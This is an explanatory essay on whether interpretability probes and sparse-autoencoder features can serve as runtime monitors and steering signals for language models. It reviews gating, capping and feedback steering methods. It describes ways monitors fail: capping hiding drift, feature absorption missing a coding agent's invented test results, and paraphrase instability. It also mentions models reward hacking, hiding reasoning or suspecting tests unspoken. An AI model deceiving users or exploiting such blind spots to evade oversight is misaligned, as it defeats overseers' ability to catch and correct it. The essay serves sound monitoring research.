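# Whether interpretability features remain trustworthy as runtime control signals

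## Reading a model's activations and acting on what is read

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network by examining its internal numbers. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, researchers can use these numbers to estimate properties such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is deceiving its user. For most of the field's history, researchers interpreted the estimates themselves. Developers have since begun to build such estimates into running systems, where software can use them to determine automatically whether an answer is sent, checked again or redirected. An estimate used this way is a control signal. It has to meet a different standard from a research finding, because a measurement can be informative on average and still be a poor basis for an automatic decision.

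### Activations, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Each layer computes an update from the token's list and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written $h$. In a toy model with three numbers per token, the total might start at (1, 0, 0.5). If the first layer adds (0.5, −1, 0) and the second adds (0.5, 0, 0), the activation after the second layer is $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$.

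A linear probe is the simplest tool for judging from an activation $h$, such as (2, −1, 0.5), whether the text was harmful. A researcher collects activations from texts labeled harmful or harmless, then fits a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method in much this way, as a logistic regression trained on one layer's activations. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability. With $w = (0.8, -0.4, 1.0)$ and $b = -1.5$, the toy activation scores 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of about 0.73. A person has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. This activation would trigger one if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 2.

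Researchers can also find a direction with a simpler method. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, looked for an internal signal of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Its researchers subtracted the average activation of one group of simple synthetic code examples from that of another. To check what the resulting direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about computer makers tuning their machines to do well on a speed test.

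Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful texts score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0. The harmful text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A working alarm also needs an operating point, meaning the true-positive and false-positive rates at the threshold in use, which the AUROC does not specify. At a threshold of 2.5, the alarm catches one harmful text and no harmless ones. If a change in the model or its inputs adds 2 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.75 because the order has not changed, but the same threshold now catches both harmful texts and one harmless one. Comparing probes by AUROC would not reveal this change, although users of a system that blocks on this score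 would notice it immediately.

A probe covers one property that somebody chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes the strength of each item, $f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e)$, and its decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds the results to get the approximation $\hat h$. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most strengths at zero. The dictionary items are called features, though researchers also use the word for any direction, including a probe's, that they take to represent a nameable property. The difference $h - \hat h$ is the reconstruction error.

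Suppose the toy model's dictionary has five features: plus and minus the first axis, plus and minus the second, and minus the third. On $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the encoder finds 2 units of the first feature and 1 unit of the fourth, which its offsets reduce to 1.8 and 0.9. The other three features are zero. The decoder returns (1.8, −0.9, 0), leaving an error of (0.2, −0.1, 0.5), only about 6% of the activation's squared length. But the earlier probe's score drops from 1.0 on the original activation to 0.3 on the reconstruction, below the alarm threshold of 0.5, because the dictionary has no feature for the positive third axis, where the probe puts its largest weight. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) makes the same point about interventions: error along the directions in which an intervention works directly affects the result, while error in other directions may have little effect.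 A single figure for reconstruction quality cannot distinguish these two kinds of error.

The standard way to name a feature, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), is to look at the text snippets that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it directly makes more likely. The name therefore summarises the feature's strongest activations. An alarm threshold may be set far below those, at weaker activations that nobody looked at when choosing the name.

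### What changes when nobody checks the reading

Researchers analysing a model offline can check an unreliable tool's findings before relying on them, as Anthropic did when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit used the method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which trains one language model to turn activations into text descriptions and another to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. Some descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested but did not say so in its output. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding but did not explicitly reward descriptions that were true to the model. The researchers therefore checked their findings independently, including with other interpretability techniques and varied prompts, and could have dropped any description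 that failed these checks.

A runtime system acts on a reading before anyone has checked it. A wrong reading can make the system refuse a harmless request, stop a long job halfway, or let something harmful through. Errors also accumulate, because the system may take a reading at every token. Suppose a probe fires wrongly on one harmless token in a thousand, and one firing is enough to stop the answer. If the errors were independent, a harmless answer of 2,000 tokens would have about an 86% chance of stopping early. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, and designers can average scores over many tokens. But an error rate that would satisfy almost any researcher inspecting single tokens could still make a product unusable.

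People cannot feasibly check every reading. Goodfire says that one recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. A second language model could judge the first one's output instead, but Goodfire calls this slow and prohibitively expensive. Goodfire has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a linear probe does require much less computation, because it needs only one weighted sum over numbers the model has already computed.

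Laboratories also want these signals now because a model's text may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding a model's mechanisms, towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is a worry that overseers who read only outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations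 directly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar concern. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer says monitoring prevents harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. They found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

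All this supports the need for another instrument, but it does not show that activation readings are good enough. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Laboratories are still going ahead. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and, eventually, human responders.

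### Observer, controller and actuator

Control engineers name three parts of a system that measures something and acts on the result. The observer estimates the state of the thing being controlled, the controller determines what change to make, and the actuator makes it. In a car's cruise control, the observer estimates the speed from how fast the wheels turn, the controller compares it with the speed the driver set, and the actuator opens or closes the throttle.

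In a language model, the observer is the probe or SAE that turns an activation into a reading. The controller is often a single line of code that compares the reading with a threshold. The actuator can be a switch that withholds the answer, or it can steer the model by editing activations during the run, typically by adding a multiple of some direction $v$, so that the activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Clamping is a variant of steering that holds a feature at a fixed value, regardless of its natural value.

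Erramilli uses "observer" for any estimate that guides an intervention, and requires it to predict what the intervention will do at the size the system will apply. Ordinary probes are not fitted to make that prediction. A score of 1.0 means that an activation resembles the harmful examples in the training set, but does not indicate what would happen if someone pushed the activation the other way. In a car, the speed sensor and the throttle are separate parts, and engineers test each of them. An activation-steering system often uses one direction for both jobs, reading along it to detect a property and pushing along it to change the property. This makes it easy to mistake evidence that the direction detects the property for evidence that pushing along it will change the property as intended.

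### Five premises

The case for letting a reading decide what happens to a running model rests on five premises.

1. *Accuracy.* On ordinary inputs, the reading tracks the property that it is named after.
2. *Stability.* A threshold keeps its error rates across different inputs and versions of the model.
3. *Sufficiency.* The reading separates cases that need different actions.
4. *Control.* Editing activations along the feature changes the behaviour in question and little else.
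5. *Persistence.* The reading stays valid while the intervention is active.

Accuracy does not guarantee any of the later premises. When the alarm's scores all rose by 2, it ranked texts exactly as well as before, but its threshold was useless, so stability needs separate evidence. Sufficiency can fail even when the reading is correct every time. Suppose a "deception" feature is equally active when a model writes a swindler's lines for a novel and when it tells its user that it ran tests it never ran. Both cases involve deception, but only the second calls for intervention. A better deception probe would not help, because the system needs additional information, such as who is deceiving whom.

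Control fails when the feature accompanies the behaviour without causing it, just as holding down a speedometer needle does not slow the car even though the needle tracks its speed well.

Persistence is the least familiar of the five. Suppose a system steers the toy activation away from harm by subtracting half of the probe's weight vector, then applies the probe again at the same point. The score falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The subtraction lowers the score by 0.9 for any activation, even one from a model that goes on to write the same harmful text, so the second score mostly measures the edit.

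A system that only flags or blocks does not need control or persistence. It does not manipulate the feature, so a reliable correlate of harm works as well as a cause. Withholding an answer also leaves no altered activations for the probe to misread. If an agent continues after a block, its context includes a notice that its action failed, but its activations still come from an unedited model. Whether the threshold holds on such inputs is a question of stability. Blocking also requires less in terms of sufficiency, because the reading only has to separate cases where the system should stop from those where it should continue.

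Steering needs all five. It depends on control because the system now intervenes on the feature itself, and it needs a stronger form of sufficiency because the controller must choose how hard to push as well as whether to push. It depends on persistence because the system must eventually ease off, push harder or stop, and it has to base that decision on readings from a model it has already altered. A designer can avoid this last problem by applying a push of fixed size regardless of the readings. This is called open-loop operation, whereas a closed loop uses readings taken along the way to adjust the intervention. An open-loop push may still change the model's behaviour usefully, but it has no control signal, so the system cannot detect when the push is too strong.

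## How a reading is connected to an intervention

An operator can connect the same reading to a queue for human reviewers or to code that rewrites the model's activations at every token. In the queue, the reading determines only whether a person reviews the case, while in the code it determines whether to steer the model, how strongly, and when to stop. More of the five premises have to hold as the reading determines more of the intervention.

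### Flags and blocks

An operator gives a reading the least authority when it can only trigger something outside the model. Suppose the operator sends every case that scores above 0.5 to a reviewer and withholds any answer that scores above 2. The toy activation scores 1.0, so the reviewer sees it but the answer still goes out. OpenAI's Layer 0 probes are the first stage of such a system. Because the reviewer can dismiss false alarms, the operator can set a low threshold for escalation, although a harmful case that scores 0.4 never reaches the reviewer. Flagging relies on the reading's accuracy and stability, and blocking also relies on its sufficiency, because nobody adds information before the answer is withheld.

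Some readings are good enough to trigger a flag but not a block. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots slip out of the helpful character that developers train them to play. They had three open models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. For each model, they then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average activation for its ordinary answers. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. The reading is an activation's projection on this axis, or how far it extends in that direction. A low projection means the model has drifted from its usual character.

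The researchers assigned the model a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the model had drifted in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model, so drift accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare at the Assistant end, so a high projection is decent evidence that a conversation is going well, but a low one is only a reason to review it. In simulated conversations, models drifted most when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature, so blocking conversations with low projections would often cut off someone in distress.

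### Gates

A gate uses the reading to determine whether to steer. Without one, a steering vector can disrupt text that doesn't need steering. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) built a vector to steer a model away from bananas and applied it to the prompt "Once upon a time". Without steering, the model wrote about an old man in a forest, but with the vector it wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class. When a gate weakened the vector on text unrelated to bananas, the model wrote about the old man again.

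Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, uses two vectors. The condition vector $c$ helps to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the behaviour vector $v$ pushes the model towards refusing:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation along $c$, and sim is the cosine of the angle between that part and the whole activation. The function $f$ returns 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. If $c$ is the third axis, the part of the toy activation (2, −1, 0.5) along it is (0, 0, 0.5), and the similarity is 0.5/2.29, or about 0.22.

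Lee and colleagues derived the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one. A grid search tried different layers, thresholds and comparison directions, and kept the combination that best separated the two groups. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the selected rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell *below* 0.048. On prompts that the search had not used, steering with this gate raised the model's refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, and of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%. Steering without a gate made models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

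A rule that fires on low similarity will fire on any activation with little of $c$ in it, whether the prompt is harmful or merely unlike the harmless examples. This may help to explain a result in *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method. On Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics problems fell mostly on the refusal side of CAST's threshold, and CAST scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks. However, when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at settings that limited the loss of general knowledge, CAST left the knowledge score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged. Still, the *AlphaSteer* result shows that a false reading can remove a whole capability when it triggers an intervention, rather than just wasting a reviewer's time.

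Once CAST's condition is met, the system adds the vector at every later step of the answer. CAST therefore needs accuracy, stability, control and a yes-or-no form of sufficiency, but hardly any persistence, because it does not use later readings to reduce the steering. But one wrong reading of the prompt steers the entire answer.

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) replaces the switch with a dimmer. A probe returns a probability $g(h)$ between 0 and 1 for each token, and the system blends the original activation with the steered version $T(h)$ in that proportion:

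$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

If $T$ adds $\alpha v$, the token receives $g(h)\alpha v$. The toy activation, with a probability of 0.73, would receive 73% of $\alpha v$. The researchers trained the probes on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Under the same limits on lost fluency and knowledge, plain steering cut the same Qwen model's toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding DSAS lowered it to 9.8%.

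Using a probe's probability to set the strength of an intervention requires the stronger form of sufficiency. The researchers checked that the probes were well calibrated, so that text rated 0.9 is toxic about nine times in ten. This does not imply that such text should get 90% of the full intervention, because a mildly rude sentence and a vicious one could both score 0.9.

CAST and DSAS decide when to steer, but they then apply the whole vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, added a gate for each individual number in the activation:

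$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

The term $g(h)$ is the CAST or DSAS gate, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the two masks contain only zeros and ones. The system computes the first mask once. This mask keeps an entry only if that entry alone reliably separates unwanted from wanted text, which with 700 examples of each requires an AUROC outside roughly 0.39 to 0.61. The second mask changes with every token and keeps an entry only if the entry's current value fits a bell curve for unwanted text better than one for wanted text.

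Suppose the full push on (2, −1, 0.5) is (−1, 0.5, −1). The second entry has an AUROC of 0.52, so the first mask removes the push on it. The first entry averages 2 in toxic text and 0 elsewhere, so a value of 2 looks toxic and the push applies. The third entry averages 3 in toxic text and 0 elsewhere, so 0.5 looks harmless if the two curves are equally wide, and the second mask removes that push. Only the first entry changes, giving (1, −1, 0.5).

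On Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering. With the same limit on lost capability for each method, DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. Adding GAPS to CAST lowered the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. A narrower edit should make the control premise easier to satisfy, but the system now depends on thousands of small readings, and each entry's fitted curves must stay valid on new inputs.

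### Caps

With a cap, the reading also fixes the exact size of the edit. Lu and colleagues call their version activation capping, although on the Assistant Axis it works as a floor:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

In this formula, $v$ is the unit vector along the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation on it, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is 1.2 and $\tau$ is 2, the difference is −0.8, so the formula adds $0.8v$ and the projection becomes 2. If the projection is 2.5, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. The formula never changes the part of the activation perpendicular to the axis.

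To choose $\tau$, the researchers measured projections across 912,000 responses, some in the model's usual character and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as floors, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between preventing harm and preserving ability. It is also close to the average projection of an ordinary Assistant response. Ordinary responses fall on both sides of that average, so the cap presumably raises the projections of many replies that had nothing wrong with them. The correction is small just below the floor and grows as the model drifts further.

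Capping helped only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once. They settled on eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, here by assigning the model a persona likely to comply. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same overall, and some settings improved a few of them slightly.

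These jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on unprotected models, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of attempts successful. The researchers picked the layers and the percentile using these evaluations, so the cap may do somewhat worse on new prompts. They also tried the cap on longer conversations. In one, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

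Small errors in the reading matter less with a cap than with a switch. An activation that reads slightly too low gets a slight push, whereas in CAST a tiny error near the threshold can trigger the whole vector. But the cap depends more on the scale of the reading, because the distance below $\tau$ has to reflect how much correction the model needs. The floor also has to be in the right place. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen 3 32B. If a language's typical answer projects below the English floor, the cap edits even typical answers in that language.

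Robotics researchers have built a cap with two sides. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with models that take camera images and written instructions and output a robot's movements. A linear probe estimates some feature of the movement. If the estimate $\hat\xi$ lies inside a target interval, the controller does nothing. If it is above the upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, the controller adds the smallest edit that brings it back to the limit:

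$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The lower limit works the same way. The toy probe has weights $w = (0.8, -0.4, 1.0)$. If its reading is 1.0 and the upper limit is 0.5, the edit is −0.5/1.8 times $w$, or about (−0.22, 0.11, −0.28).

The controller kept the model within its limits more often, both in a simulator and on a real robot. It did not reduce task performance and added only about 1% to the computation. The formula guarantees that the estimate ends up inside the interval, but not that the robot's movement does. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore define "feature-observability" and "feature-controllability" as separate properties and test for each.

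### Feedback across layers

CAST takes its reading before the edit that the reading triggers. A feedback controller also needs readings that its own edits can affect, because otherwise it can't correct itself. Systems that edit several layers already get some readings of this kind. DSAS has a gate at every steered layer, and the later gates read activations that earlier edits have changed. If the first edits move a token away from toxicity, the later gates return lower values and the later edits are weaker. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained these gates on unedited activations, which could have made them unreliable on edited ones. But a version trained on edited activations did about as well overall, so the mismatch seems to have mattered little for toxicity.

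Stacked caps can hide drift from a monitor that reads the same axis. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes both monitoring the axis to detect drift and capping it to prevent drift. An operator who wants to do both has to take the monitoring reading before the first cap, because immediately after a cap the projection is never below $\tau$, however far the model had drifted.

Engineers' standard feedback device is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It compares a measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a correction from the error $e$:

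$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are constants that set the weight of each term. Suppose a cruise control has only the proportional term, and the car is on a hill that would slow it by 10 km/h. If the controller restores 4 km/h for every 1 km/h of error, the car settles 2 km/h below the set speed, where the error produces 8 km/h of correction. The remaining 2 km/h is called the steady-state error. The integral term removes it by building up while any shortfall remains, but this can carry the car past the set speed. The derivative term reduces this overshoot by reacting to how fast the error is changing.

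Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this scheme to a language model by treating its layers as moments in time. Their error at layer $k$, written $r(k)$, is the average activation for wanted examples minus the average for unwanted ones. Several common steering methods use a multiple of this difference as their steering vector, which the researchers argue makes them proportional controllers. They prove that, in a simplified model of how the error passes through the layers, such methods leave a steady-state error whenever there is a lasting disturbance. PID Steering adds the missing terms:

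$$u(k) = K_p\,r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

If the differences at the first three layers are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 along one direction, and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the push at the third layer is 0.5 + 0.16 − 0.005 = 0.655. A purely proportional method would push by 0.5.

On Llama 3 8B, a classifier rated 5.80% of unsteered continuations as toxic. The best competing method reduced this to 1.21%, and PID Steering reduced it to 0.72%. On Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 4.17% without steering to 0.68% with the best competing method and 0.51% with PID Steering. PID Steering had the lowest rate on both models, but the spreads over ten runs overlap. On Gemma, it also had the worst perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary writing) on Wikipedia text.

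These results provide little evidence about whether a live reading can be trusted. Each $r(k)$ is an average over training examples, so the system can compute the vectors before any user enters a prompt. If it then adds them without further adjustment, every prompt gets the same intervention. The designer uses feedback to prepare the intervention, but the running system is open loop. Such a system needs control to work, but it doesn't need an accurate current reading.

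*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a feedback method that measures the activation at each layer at run time, compares the feature's value with a target, and scales the correction to the gap. It calculates the gains for these corrections from linear approximations of the model's layers, using a classical technique that balances the remaining error against the size of the corrections. Prompts that produce different feature values therefore receive different edits. This feedback makes the method depend on each reading being accurate and remaining so from one edited layer to the next.

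### Feedback across tokens and movements

A controller can also work along the answer instead of up through the layers. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), from Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, keeps the direction and size of the push fixed and decides only which tokens receive it, subject to a budget. At token $t$, it measures the activation's projection on the steering direction and expresses it in standard deviations from a typical value, written $\hat s_t$. It then compares this with a setpoint $s^*$:

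$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

The probability of pushing the token is $p_t$, limited to between 0 and 1, and $p_0$ is a baseline that keeps the amount of pushing near the budget. The running error $\bar e_t$ is a leaky integral, in which older errors gradually fade. For a token one standard deviation below the setpoint, with $p_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa_p = 0.1$, $\kappa_i = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the chance of a push is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 36% if the running error was zero before that token. If the answer has long been one standard deviation below the setpoint, the chance is 60%.

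The researchers tested CLABS on two models, using it to reduce toxicity or induce fear or sadness. On the emotion tasks, it achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering about half of them. It also reduced text quality much less. When they steered Gemma 2 2B against toxicity on ordinary instructions, the perplexity of its answers rose from 23.0 to 41.2 with every token steered, to 30.2 with a random half steered, and to 23.9 with CLABS steering half.

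Most of this gain seems to come from reading the state rather than remembering it. The researchers tested a gate without memory, which steers the tokens with the lowest current projection. At the half budget, its perplexity was 24.5, well within the margin of error of CLABS. Two AI judges compared each method's answers with the unsteered model's, and both chose the memoryless gate's answers slightly more often than they chose CLABS's. The memory helped mainly when the budget was very small.

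CLABS takes each reading at the layer where it steers, just before any push to that token. These models are transformers, so a push at one layer affects later tokens only through higher layers and through the words the model goes on to choose. Earlier pushes can therefore change the reading only through the text. This avoids the problem of the toy probe whose score fell by 0.9 simply because the system had subtracted part of the probe's weights. CLABS still needs persistence in a weaker sense, because the projection has to mean the same thing in text written under steering as in the text used for calibration.

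Editing a robot model's activations can affect its later inputs, because the robot's movements change what it observes next. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered ten neurons in the robot model OpenVLA to make the arm move higher or faster. In simulation, the unsteered model completed 71.4% of its tasks. Steering at a high fixed strength reduced this to 27.4% for height and 1.8% for speed. With a PID controller that adjusted the strength at every step, the success rates were 71% for height and 72.5% for speed. With a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with rewards, they were 73.9% and 76.1%.

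The PID controller preserved success in these simulations partly because it barely changed the arm's speed. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the arm moved at 14.2 cm/s without steering and 14.3 cm/s with it, against a target of 30 cm/s. PID control had a larger effect on speed in a second benchmark, raising the average from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s while success rose from 40% to 45.8%. The fixed setting reached 25.2 cm/s there but completed only 14.9% of the tasks.

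The PID controller also takes its readings from the arm's actual height or speed, not from an activation. Its results support using feedback, but they do not test an interpretability feature as the sensor. The reinforcement-learning controller does read the ten neurons, along with its own previous settings and the time elapsed. However, Babu and colleagues trained it separately for each task and rewarded it for finishing, so it could learn what those readings implied for that task even if the neurons did not mean what their labels suggest.

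## Whether a feature tracks the property it is named after

Gates, caps and feedback controllers all act on a number named after a property, such as "toxicity" or "harmful intent". The accuracy premise holds if that number tracks the property on ordinary inputs when nobody is editing the model. SAE features and probes tend to fail this test for different reasons. An SAE feature is named only after it has been learned, so the name may not fit. A probe is trained on examples labeled for the named property, but those labels may also correlate with something else.

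### Names that do not fit

People usually name an SAE feature after the texts that activate it most. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared some of these names with what the features detect. They worked mainly with public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and collected 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks. For each task, they looked for the single feature that best separated the two answers. The best feature for recognising Italian places had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An operator who relied on that label to detect mentions of researchers would have received alerts about Italian places instead.

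Other names are correct but too broad. One feature was labeled "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature was most active on English and completely inactive on French. A list of the feature's strongest English activations would not have shown this limit.

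Labelling methods can improve on using only a feature's strongest activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a procedure that also gives the labelling model weaker activations and texts on which the feature is inactive. It then tests whether the label predicts how active the feature is on new text. This catches many bad labels. However, a low alarm threshold depends on weak activations, and the same team notes that these often don't seem to have a clear meaning.

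### Absorption and splitting

Even a well-named feature can be inactive on some of the cases its name covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could spell it. A feature specific to "short" was active instead.

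The "short" feature also encoded the word's first letter, in place of the "starts with S" feature. The S component of its direction was only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active on that word, so its total S contribution was similar. Removing the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers took out its S component beforehand, removing the rest had no significant effect. They call it absorption when a specific feature takes over the content of a general one, which then does not activate.

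Absorption happens because SAE training rewards using few features. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone at strength 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, as long as the "starts with S" feature is off for this word. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one property always implies another in this way. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

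Many properties that a safety monitor looks for include narrower ones. For example, inventing a test result is always a kind of deception. If a dictionary had a feature for each, the deception feature could fail to activate when a coding agent invents a test result, and an alarm based on that feature would miss the case. The model would still represent the deception, but through the feature for invented test results, which isn't connected to the alarm.

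Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption. In another of the Gemma SAEs, one feature responded to words starting with a lower-case "l" and a second to words starting with a capital "L". Someone monitoring only one of these features would miss words in the other case, but the split is regular, so a small probe that uses both features detects the letter well. Chanin and colleagues found such splits by adding features to a probe one at a time and looking for a jump in performance. Absorption leaves scattered gaps that depend on which features the dictionary contains, so an operator can't fill them by adding one or two more features.

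### Competition for a limited number of places

Many recent SAEs limit the number of active features. A TopK SAE scores every feature, then sets all but the $k$ highest scores to zero, along with any negative ones. A feature's reading therefore depends on the other features' scores as well as its own. Suppose $k$ is 2, a deception feature scores 3.1, and the two highest scores among the other features are 5.0 and 3.0. The deception feature is active. If rewording the text raises the 3.0 to 3.2, the deception feature reads zero, even though its own score hasn't changed.

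Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this kind of loss occurs. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and had a language model paraphrase texts without changing their meaning. They counted how often features active on the original text were also active on the paraphrase. Common features almost always stayed active. Rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, stayed active 64.5% of the time with $k$ at 32, 59.1% at 64 and 49.7% at 128. Making the dictionary four times larger changed the rate for rare features by less than two percentage points.

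Features became less reliable as $k$, the number of features the SAE keeps active, increased. The researchers attribute this to the cutoff moving down among weak features with nearly equal scores, where a small change reorders them. As $k$ grew, the share of texts with almost no gap between scores at the cutoff rose from 10% to 54%. In the SAE with the largest $k$, features just above the cutoff disappeared from 94% of paraphrases, while those furthest above it disappeared from 0.6%. Reconstruction error fell as $k$ grew, so a developer who chose an SAE by that measure would have picked the least reliable one.

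Some of the decline may come from what the survival rate counts. A larger budget admits weak activations that a smaller one would have excluded, and these are the easiest to lose. Some features also drop out because their score falls below zero, even though no other feature outranks them. However, the averages leave out features active on less than 0.5% of activations, and a feature for a particular kind of misconduct could easily be that rare.

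Huang and colleagues propose a repair called pairwise rank stabilization. During training, they add a penalty whenever a feature that is active on a text fails to score clearly above the features just below the cutoff on its paraphrase:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\max\big(0,\ \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big)\big]$$

Here $a_i(x')$ is the feature's score on the paraphrase, $B(x')$ is a soft average of the scores of the eight features just below the cutoff, $\gamma$ is the required lead, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. On texts not used to design the method, the survival rate of rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, and reconstruction remained almost as accurate. A cruder attempt to widen the gap at the cutoff for every text quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less reliable. The repair did not transfer well to other models, adding 1.7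 points on a Qwen model, where survival was already 92.9%, and nothing on Gemma 2 9B.

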